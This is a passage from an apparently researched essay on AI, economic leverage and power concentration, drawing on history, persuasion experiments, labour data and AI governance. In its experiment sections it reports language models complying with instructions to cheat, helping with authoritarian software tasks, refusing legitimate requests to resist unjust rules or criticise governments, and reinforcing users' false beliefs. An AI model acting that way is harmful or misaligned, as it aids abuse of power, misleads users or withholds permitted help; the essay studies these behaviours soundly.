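Other evidence supports the idea that existing institutions matter. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared each of 12 countries where oil discoveries had peaked with a weighted mix of countries that had no such peak but otherwise looked similar. Most of the 12 ended up less democratic than their comparison mix, by 8% on average, but India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found signs of a curse when they did not account for earlier democratic institutions.

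Wealth may protect democracies too. In Ross's model, an oil field that produces $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income is $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

These findings are encouraging for rich democracies that expect a windfall from AI. But fuel exports were worth only 13% of Norway's national output in 1995, compared with 46% of Kuwait's, so Norway still needed its people to produce most of its income. Its experience shows that a democracy can cope with a large windfall, but leaves open whether one could cope if the windfall were nearly the whole economy.

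Other oil-exporting states may not be as generous as Kuwait. Nigeria relied on oil exports about as heavily, but it has far more people to share the money, and most of them are poor.

Kuwait also still needs workers. About two-thirds of its residents are foreigners, who do most of the work outside government. They have some economic leverage because the country couldn't function without them. Politically, though, they are the closest thing in these cases to a workforce of machines, because they can't vote and the government can deport those who cause trouble and recruit others.

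### Soldiers, votes and taxes

Railways made it possible to move and feed armies of millions, and for more than a century governments conscripted ordinary men to fill them. In *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (2018), Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues tested whether those men got the vote in return. They examined countries from 1817 onwards where some men still couldn't vote, and counted 47 times that a country gave more men the vote.

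| Situation | Chance that more men get the vote in a given year |
|---|---|
| No conscription, in peace or war | About 1.5% |
| Conscription in peacetime | 2.3% |
| Conscription in wartime | 11.9% |

If those chances stayed the same each year, a country with conscription would have about a 40% chance of extending the vote during a four-year war, compared with 6% for a country without it. Britain, for example, introduced conscription during the First World War and gave all men the vote in 1918. But the wartime estimate must rest on few cases, because there were only 47 extensions altogether.

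Ingesson and colleagues considered whether governments give men the vote to make conscription seem fair or because they fear large numbers of armed men. If fear were the main reason, the effect should be greatest just after a war, when soldiers come home, and extend to other democratic reforms. They found neither pattern, so they favour the fairness explanation.

The vote also didn't always bring much power. Otto von Bismarck gave it to all German men over 25 in 1871, after a war against France, but his government answered to the emperor rather than to parliament. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and the change from autocracy to democracy. Coups were also no less likely with conscript armies than with professional ones, and conscripts took part in Chile's coup in 1973. This bears on the fear of robot soldiers that can't refuse orders, because human soldiers often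 haven't refused them either.

War seems to have done more than wider voting rights to raise taxes on the rich. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) argues that mass mobilisation led people to demand that the rich pay more, since the poor were already risking their lives. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) compared inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000, in 19 countries according to the political science site Good Authority. It found very strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised these taxes and little evidence that wider voting rights did.

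Governments also needed money to repay war debts, and taxing the rich is a good way to raise it. In *The Costs of War*, Tchaouchev (2025) tried to separate this need from demands for fairness by comparing places within Britain, which all shared the same national debt. Tchaouchev matched the home addresses of 839,626 British soldiers who died in the First World War to 509 constituencies in England and Wales. For each extra percentage point of local conscripts who died, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote between 1918 and 1935. Members of Parliament from places with more deaths were also more likely to support progressive taxes in 424 votes, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives.

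This is good evidence that sacrifice changed what voters wanted and what politicians did, though Tchaouchev doesn't rule out that debt mattered too. The same grievance can also push politics in other directions, as in Germany, where a study Tchaouchev cites found more support for the extreme right in places with more war deaths. Dorr and Shin's *War, inequality, and taxation* (2020), a study of up to 18 countries, found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the resources to prevent it.

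Precise long-range weapons later made huge armies less useful, and many countries switched to smaller professional forces. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from anyone. Taxes on the rich fell, however, and EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of a later book by Scheve and Stasavage, links this to fading memories of the world wars. The timing of the tax cuts doesn't closely match the end of conscription. The United States cut its top income tax rate from 91% to 70% in the mid-1960s, while it was still drafting men. Britain taxed the highest salaries at 83% until 1979, almost two decades after its last call-up.

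People therefore kept the vote after both countries stopped needing them as soldiers, but high taxes on the rich did not last. This is mildly reassuring about elections, but both countries still needed their voters to work and pay taxes.

### Fear of revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites share power when they face a credible threat of revolt. This is hard to test using unrest within a country, because reform itself affects unrest, either by calming people or by encouraging them to demand more. *Workers of the World, Unite!*, a study of Europe between 1820 and 1938, therefore uses revolutions in neighbouring countries as a sign of how threatened rulers felt. It finds strong support for the theory, some evidence that war led to reform, and little support for the idea that the vote spread because societies were modernising.

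In March 1848, as revolution spread across Europe, King William II of the Netherlands suddenly agreed to a more liberal constitution. He reportedly said that he had turned from a conservative into a liberal overnight. The new constitution gave parliament much more power, although only a small minority of men could vote in parliamentary elections.

A revolution in a neighbouring country frightens rulers, but it also spreads ideas and may show reformers how to organise, so some governments may have given way for reasons other than fear. Fear can also lead to repression rather than reform. Prussia's king promised reforms in 1848, but his army regained control, and the next year he imposed a voting system that gave the richest taxpayers' votes far more weight than everyone else's.

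The study supports the claim that people have gained power through the threat of revolt. It can't show what would happen if that threat disappeared, because European governments in this period never had a cheap and reliable way to prevent revolts.

### What industrial machines did to workers

Britain's industrial revolution shows that machines can make a country richer for decades before most workers gain much. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

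Political rights took even longer. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to more of the middle class but to few workers, and Parliament rejected three huge petitions for universal male suffrage between 1839 and 1848. Many working men got the vote in 1867 and 1884, and the rest in 1918. A handloom weaver who lost his living to a power loom in the 1820s was unlikely to live long enough to benefit from these reforms.

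Workers eventually gained because the new machines couldn't run by themselves. Factories needed people to operate and repair the machines, mines needed people to dig the coal that fuelled them, and railways needed drivers, signalmen and clerks. Each wave of machines replaced some skills but created a need for others. Industry also brought workers together in large numbers, which made it easier to form unions and strike.

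Tractors and lorries took over the work of horses and mules, which had no other skills to fall back on. Their number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. People can vote, own shares and revolt, so they won't necessarily share the horses' fate. But the example shows why the industrial revolution is reassuring only if AI, like the power loom, leaves plenty of work that people do better.

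### When elites lost their position

Elites have also lost power when the source of their wealth or usefulness changed. British landowners dominated both houses of Parliament in 1800. In 1846, a Parliament still full of landowners voted to abolish the tariffs that kept grain prices high. Railways and steamships then brought cheap grain from America, which helped halve the price of wheat between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, and rents fell. In 1911, the House of Lords lost its power to block most laws.

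Beren Millidge cites this decline to argue that owning capital doesn't secure power. But it took more than a century, and many families stayed rich. The Grosvenors, for example, still own much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London. Manufacturers and voters displaced the landowners, but if AI did all the work, it is unclear which group of people could displace AI's owners.

Japan's samurai, a class of hereditary warriors, lost their position much faster. They had privileges and government stipends because rulers had once depended on them to fight. In 1873 a new government began conscripting commoners, and in 1876 it replaced the stipends with bonds that paid most samurai much less. When samurai in Satsuma rebelled the next year, the conscript army defeated them.

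The samurai had weapons, education and centuries of prestige, but lost their privileges within a decade after Japan's new government took power. Their case suggests that customs and status may not protect a group for long if the state can replace it. The example is imperfect because former samurai led that government, and many others found good jobs in it. The conscripts who replaced the samurai didn't gain power quickly. Japan fought major wars in 1894 and 1904, but didn't give all men the vote until 1925.

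### The limits of these comparisons

Being needed hasn't always given people power. Caribbean sugar planters depended on enslaved workers, and used violence to stop them from withholding their labour. After the Black Death made workers scarce in the fourteenth century, peasants in much of western Europe gained higher wages and more freedom, but landlords in eastern Europe later tied peasants more tightly to the land. To have power, people must also be able to refuse to work, which depends partly on the law, how well they are organised and whether they can leave.

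The opposite case, in which rulers need almost nothing from their people, has never occurred:

| Case | What rulers could do without | What they still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait since its oil boom | Taxes on citizens' income | Foreign workers and foreign protection |
| Britain and the United States after conscription | Conscripts | Workers, taxpayers and volunteer soldiers |
| Britain during industrialisation | Some skilled craft workers | Factory workers, miners and soldiers |
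| Japan in the 1870s | Samurai | Conscripts and farmers who paid taxes |

In each case, people who lost one kind of leverage could still use another, or the leverage they lost passed to other people. The leverage argument about AI assumes that people would lose their value as workers, taxpayers and soldiers at about the same time. That could be much worse than these cases suggest, because people would have no other leverage to make up for the loss. Even Kuwait's rulers, who come closest to not needing their citizens, fled when Iraq invaded in 1990 and needed hundreds of thousands of foreign soldiers to get their country back.

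## Experiments on persuasion, obedience and delegation

Experiments can test single steps of the argument, though not what happens when a whole society loses its leverage. Researchers have tested whether AI can change people's political views, whether it carries out orders that people would refuse, and whether it will help someone take power illegitimately.

### How far a conversation moves opinion

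Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest persuasion study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, people moved an average of 9.4 points towards the view the model argued for. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the original effect remained.

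The models persuaded people mainly by making many checkable claims, and their accuracy fell as a result. When told to argue with facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

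Better models gave their users a modest advantage. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. The final stage of training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of a small, freely available model's possible replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. A rich campaign could therefore gain an advantage from private training methods, but a poorer one could achieve most of the same effect with a model that runs on a laptop. Giving the AI personal information about its listener added less than a point.

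*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them helped only slightly. But when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from how much it can write in the time available.

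AI also beat professional canvassers at raising money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more. Campaigns now depend partly on people willing to argue for them, and those people also lose a little leverage if AI does that work better.

The effects on opinion mostly faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

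Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions. Their two experiments involved 14,779 people in total, and in the second, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed. AI may therefore be better at mobilising supporters than at converting opponents. Signing a petition takes only a minute, though, so these results are weak evidence about whether AI could talk people into or out of a strike.

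### When nobody has to listen

All these participants had agreed to a conversation in which AI tried to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, paid 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

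Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the quiet persuasion would have changed about 1% of votes and the open conversation about 21%. The 1% figure is too uncertain to rule out no change.

The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. The mentions that did appear had little effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded.

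Users rated the persuasive version as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which a strong warning that a chatbot was biased towards the opposing party made it 28% less persuasive.

These results count against the fear that an AI company could secretly change public opinion with one hidden instruction. But the instruction was deliberately restrained and covered only one issue. A company could train a model to slant its answers on many subjects, though Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect this by regularly asking it the same questions. The risk of losing customers restrains a company only while they can switch to a competitor, and it would do much less to restrain a government that allowed only one chatbot.

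### Whether machines obey orders that people refuse

The argument about AI-enabled coups assumes that machines would carry out orders people might refuse. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested a very small version of this assumption in experiments with more than 8,000 people.

In the main task, people watched a die roll and reported the number. They earned more money for reporting higher numbers, which gave them a reason to lie. Some people reported the number themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine by giving it exact rules, choosing the examples it learned from, or setting a dial between accuracy and profit.

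About 95% of people were honest when they did the reporting themselves, compared with roughly 12–16% of those who only had to set the dial. The dial let people profit from a lie without telling it or asking for it. Some people were just as vague when they wrote instructions in ordinary language. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the AI to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". A president could give equally vague instructions to an AI that ran the police.

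Köbis and colleagues then compared how human and machine agents responded to written instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, the human agents complied roughly 25–40% of the time and the language models roughly 60–95%, depending on the task and the model. So the people acted as a check much more often than the models did, even with trivial stakes. Explicitly banning the particular kind of cheating made the models cheat less but usually didn't stop them altogether. In a government, the person giving the orders might also be the one who would have to add such a ban.

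These percentages are a poor guide to behavior in a coup. The human agents risked little by refusing, whereas a soldier who refuses may go to prison. On the other hand, someone who will lie about a die roll may still refuse to shoot a protester. The language models tested were also older, and companies have since written rules for their models about helping people gain power.

### What the written rules require

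In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out how Anthropic wants its AI to behave. Like Davidson and colleagues, they worry that AI could replace the people whose help a power grab used to require. They therefore want Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

Claude should judge whether a bid for power is legitimate by asking whether the methods are widely seen as fair, whether elections, courts or the press can still hold the powerful person to account, and whether that person is acting openly. Postponing a required election indefinitely would fail these tests, as would building a secret loyalty into an AI system. The absolute ban covers only the most severe and flagrant attempts. Claude has to use judgement in other cases, because ordinary politics and business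 also involve seeking power.

OpenAI's rules have a similar aim but are less detailed on this point. The *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits using OpenAI's models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic processes. OpenAI also promises in *Our principles* to resist the tendency of AI to "consolidate power in the hands of the few".

The company that writes such rules can also change them. Lawfare objects to the word "constitution" because a political constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, and Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do that. The document applies to general-use Claude models, and Anthropic also has specialised models that don't fully fit it. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a LessWrong post, says it is extremely unclear what Claude should do if the people in charge of it are illegitimate. That would be the most important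 case after a successful coup.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match their intentions, so only tests can show whether a company's models behave as its rules intend.

### What models do when someone asks for power

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent 24 American and Chinese models hundreds of requests for help with changing who has power. The table shows how often the models refused on average.

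| Request | Refused |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| – from an individual | 13.8% |
| – from a whole society | 41.3% |
| A sensitive request that doesn't affect power | 20.3% |

The models treated taking power from a society as more serious than taking it from one person, but they still helped with more than half of the requests to take it from a society. The models' average refusal rates for the three kinds of power request ranged from 1% to 35%. The odds of refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which is mildly reassuring about whether AI systems would help one another gain power.

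A higher refusal rate isn't always better. Winning a competitor's licence takes power from the competitor, but there may be nothing wrong with it. The requests didn't mention methods, so the models couldn't tell fraud from fair competition. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and some models might have refused more often with it on.

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five leading models on 138 scenarios in March 2026. The requests were much more clearly authoritarian, such as designing a system to identify protest organisers by their faces. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request and Gemini resisted most, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%.

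The difference between the models almost vanished when Hall asked for routine programming work on software that already had an authoritarian purpose, and all five complied with nearly every request. In one case, GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a database of citizens' "social credit" scores without questioning what the database was for. This is a serious weakness, because a large project consists mostly of small technical jobs, and few officials would label those jobs as repression. Human programmers often do such work too, but at least some would eventually find out what they were building and might quit or tell a journalist.

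Hall tested publicly available models. He points out that such a test can't show what someone inside a government or an AI company could do with special access. The executives and heads of government in the coup scenarios would have such access.

### Refusals that help rulers

People who want to resist a ruler may need AI's help as well, and models often refuse to give it. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested how models respond to requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Models gave useful advice in only about a quarter of cases, and in about a third of cases where the authority behind the rule had no right to impose it. Even when the advice posed no separate danger, they refused about 60% of the time.

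The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports a similar problem with criticism of governments. The board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about online content, asked ten commercial models to write material criticising leaders around the world. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the government was repressive. The board sent its requests from Australia to computers mostly in the United States, so the refusals affected people outside the countries concerned.

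Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, looked for a political pattern in ten models' refusals by changing only the country in each request. Chinese-made models were substantially more likely to refuse if the country was China. Requests to organise people were refused more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese censorship similarly found that censors often tolerate criticism but suppress anything that could help people act together. The experiment can't show whether regulation caused the pattern, since the models also differ in their training data and design.

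In Acemoglu's model of revolt, people have leverage only if they can organise. A government could weaken that leverage without using AI to persuade anyone, by stopping AI from helping people organise, especially once they relied on it to write, translate and plan.

### Whether the effects add up

If 100 million voters all used the same chatbot and it pushed them all in the same direction, a shift of one percentage point would move a million votes, enough to decide many elections. If half of them used a rival that pushed equally hard the other way, the two effects would cancel out. None of these experiments tested rival chatbots across a whole population, or followed people for years while they argued with friends and read the news, and while companies adjusted their models in response.

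Weekly surveys in the eight-week study found no sign that the persuasive effect grew over time. But eight weeks is short, and people who rely on AI for most of what they know may respond differently from people who have just started using a chatbot. The participants also still had jobs, votes and other sources of information, so the experiment couldn't test what happens to people who have lost their leverage.

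Equal access to AI might not mean equal influence. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a company could decide which positions its models will argue for. Even if both sides in an election could use the best AI, the company could still favour one of them.

Competition between AI companies makes hidden persuasion harder, because rivals can expose a slant and users can leave. But it also makes refusal less useful, because someone who wants help with repression needs only one capable model that will give it. In Hall's test, anyone Claude and ChatGPT refused could have gone to DeepSeek. A single dominant company could prevent this, but it alone would decide what its AI refused to do and what it argued for.

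## What can be observed in today's AI use, economy and governments

If AI is already starting to take influence away from most people, signs of this should appear in what people ask chatbots, whom employers hire, who owns AI systems, and how governments treat AI companies. Each of these signs could also have an ordinary cause.

### How people hand decisions to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors also helped write the paper that named gradual disempowerment.

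They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, push them to put the economy ahead of the nature they care about, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

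A transcript seldom reveals what a person really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. A small AI model filtered out conversations where this hardly mattered, such as requests for help with code. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". A conversation was severe if, for instance, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot, or if the user left many decisions in different parts of life to Claude. These are the approximate rates, from Anthropic's summary of the study:

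| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use. Rates were also higher among people in distress and people who treated Claude as an authority.

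Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message Claude had written. Some regretted it at once and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably too low, since few people come back to tell a chatbot that its advice went wrong.

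These users asked Claude who was right in a quarrel or what to write next, and mostly accepted the answer. Claude rarely steered them. This is closer to people voluntarily giving up their judgement, as Mohiam warns in *Dune*, than to a machine manipulating them.

Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to conversations in general. Ratings fell below average when users had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but people who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. These ratings matter because companies use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the programs that stand in for human preferences during training, using 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement. Choosing the answers the program scored highest did not much change how common such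 behaviour was, so training of this kind may neither worsen the problem much nor do much to fix it.

The trend is less clear. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics can't fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users leave ratings to complain about them, and emotional conversations make up a larger share of the rated conversations. Signs of actual harm also rose in the summer of 2025, then fell.

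The ratings are rough. Over 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. Small errors also matter a lot because severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those errors would account for well over half of the severe cases in the table's top row.

Sharma and colleagues connect all this to a society-wide loss of influence. People will have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems that work alone. If these teams do better than people without AI, but their work reflects their human members' values less faithfully, then more and more of the work that shapes the economy and culture would drift away from what anyone values.

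This link is weak evidence because the study tests neither half of the supposition. It doesn't compare teams with people working alone, and most of the worrying conversations are about people's private lives, not how they run companies or ministries. The filter also removed much of the technical work, where AI is already replacing human effort. The study's definition of empowerment also leaves out leverage. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered in their sense, by understanding the situation and acting on their own values, so a worker who had lost both job and vote could be too. They accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without the kind they measured.

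The study establishes that some people will hand over decisions they care about without any pressure, and that their approval is a poor guide to whether they should. It would be much stronger evidence for the larger claim if the rates kept rising for years in random samples of conversations with chatbots from several companies, and if managers, officials and voters showed the same pattern when they made decisions.

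### Who is losing work

Step four of the claim, the loss of leverage, depends largely on employers no longer needing people. The best-known evidence that this has begun comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, employment had fallen by 16% relative to other jobs, after accounting for changes at each firm. Employment of experienced workers held steady.

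Smith's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) gives results from an August 2026 revision of the study, which uses a somewhat different measure. On that measure, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The shortfall is relative to young people's employment in less exposed jobs. If the number of young people in those jobs had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% shortfall would mean that the number in exposed jobs had fallen from 100 to about 89, a drop of about 11%.

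Employers reduced their number of young workers mostly by hiring fewer, without dismissing more. The declines are in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people use it to help them work. Young people have also lost ground in jobs based on textbook knowledge, while older people have gained in jobs that depend on experience. These patterns fit Drago and Laine's prediction that companies will replace staff from the bottom up. Base pay has hardly changed so far.

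Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they see no economy-wide loss of jobs. The gap remains when they leave out technology companies or allow for higher interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, part of it began before many people used generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used one of those national surveys and found that unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader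 rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

Both findings could be correct. A graduate who can't get a programming job and instead works in a café or stays at university for another degree reduces employment in the exposed jobs without adding to unemployment. On this reading, AI has so far affected which jobs young people get more than whether they get one. Fairlie and Wu's result is also compatible with an effect too small to distinguish from chance in a survey of this size.

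Workers' own reports suggest even less disruption. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in July and August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6% had found a kind of job that didn't exist before AI and 9% had won a promotion they connected with it. But 3% of the American labour force would be around five million people. The question also can't detect the effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because people who were never hired can't report losing a job. And people don't always know why they lost a job, and employers may find it convenient to blame AI.

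The labour share would be a more direct measure of who gains. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers in American businesses outside farming received about 54% of the income those businesses produced in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. AI can't explain the whole decline, because the share had already dropped by several percentage points between 2000 and the early 2010s, before companies had chatbots that could replace workers. Economists have blamed globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies. If AI were now responsible, the share should be falling fastest in the industries that use it most.

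Governments also still depend on people's work. In the 2024 fiscal year, personal income and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and taxes on company profits about a tenth. Some of the personal income tax falls on investment income, but the intelligence curse can't have advanced far in a country that raises its revenue this way.

These figures offer little reassurance about the longer term, because in some economic models wages rise for years before they collapse. The gap for young workers would confirm the concern if it spread to experienced workers in the same occupations, their pay then fell, and governments began to collect more revenue from AI companies than from employees. If young workers recovered while AI kept improving, it would seem more likely that the study had recorded a few bad years for graduates.

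### Who owns the machines

The concentration in chips and computing power that Stead and Hobbs describe is among companies. Millions of people own shares in those companies, often through a pension, so the money is spread more widely than control is. In 2025, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held about half of the votes at its parent company through special shares, and Mark Zuckerberg held around 60% of the votes at Meta. At OpenAI, by contrast, a non-profit foundation appointed the board and owned roughly a quarter of the company after it reorganised in October 2025, while Microsoft owned slightly more than a quarter.

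Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total, and the price rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By those figures, the public bought only about a twentieth of the company.

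The public got an even smaller share of the control. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that a special class of share will let the founders largely run Anthropic for as long as they like. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic created to keep the company to its mission. The trust takes over only when enough founders have left. If Anthropic's AI becomes as powerful as its leaders expect, a handful of people will decide what happens to it, even if many others get rich from the shares.

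Falling prices suggest the opposite trend. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering questions on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent within 18 months. Access is also wide. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading models.

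So far, the companies haven't made much profit either. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its stock market value therefore depends on investors' expectations of later profits, and such expectations have been wrong before. Cisco, which made equipment for the internet, was briefly the most valuable company in the world in 2000. Its shares lost more than three-quarters of their value within about two years, even though the internet did change the economy.

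Power can stay concentrated even as AI prices fall. The AI that quickly gets cheap is last year's, and the leading companies also have stronger models they haven't released. Even a model that anyone can download needs computers to run on. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. A hobbyist with an equally good model could run a few copies, while the company runs millions.

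Concentration would look more likely if prices stopped falling while demand grew, if profit margins rose well above those of other industries, or if companies kept their best models to themselves for longer. It would look less likely if the best open models took less time to match the best closed ones, particularly if small firms and universities could also afford the computers.

### Anthropic against the Department of War

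In 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US government use its model Claude however the government wished. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 with the US Department of Defense, which President Donald Trump's administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of people in the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic argued that AI wasn't yet reliable enough to be safe in autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights.

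The negotiations failed after some months, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain under two laws. Trump banned the company's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors not to do business with it. Anthropic says the declaration cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

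Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one of them down as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, the department could still reject Anthropic's terms and use another supplier, but it couldn't punish the company outside the disputed contract.

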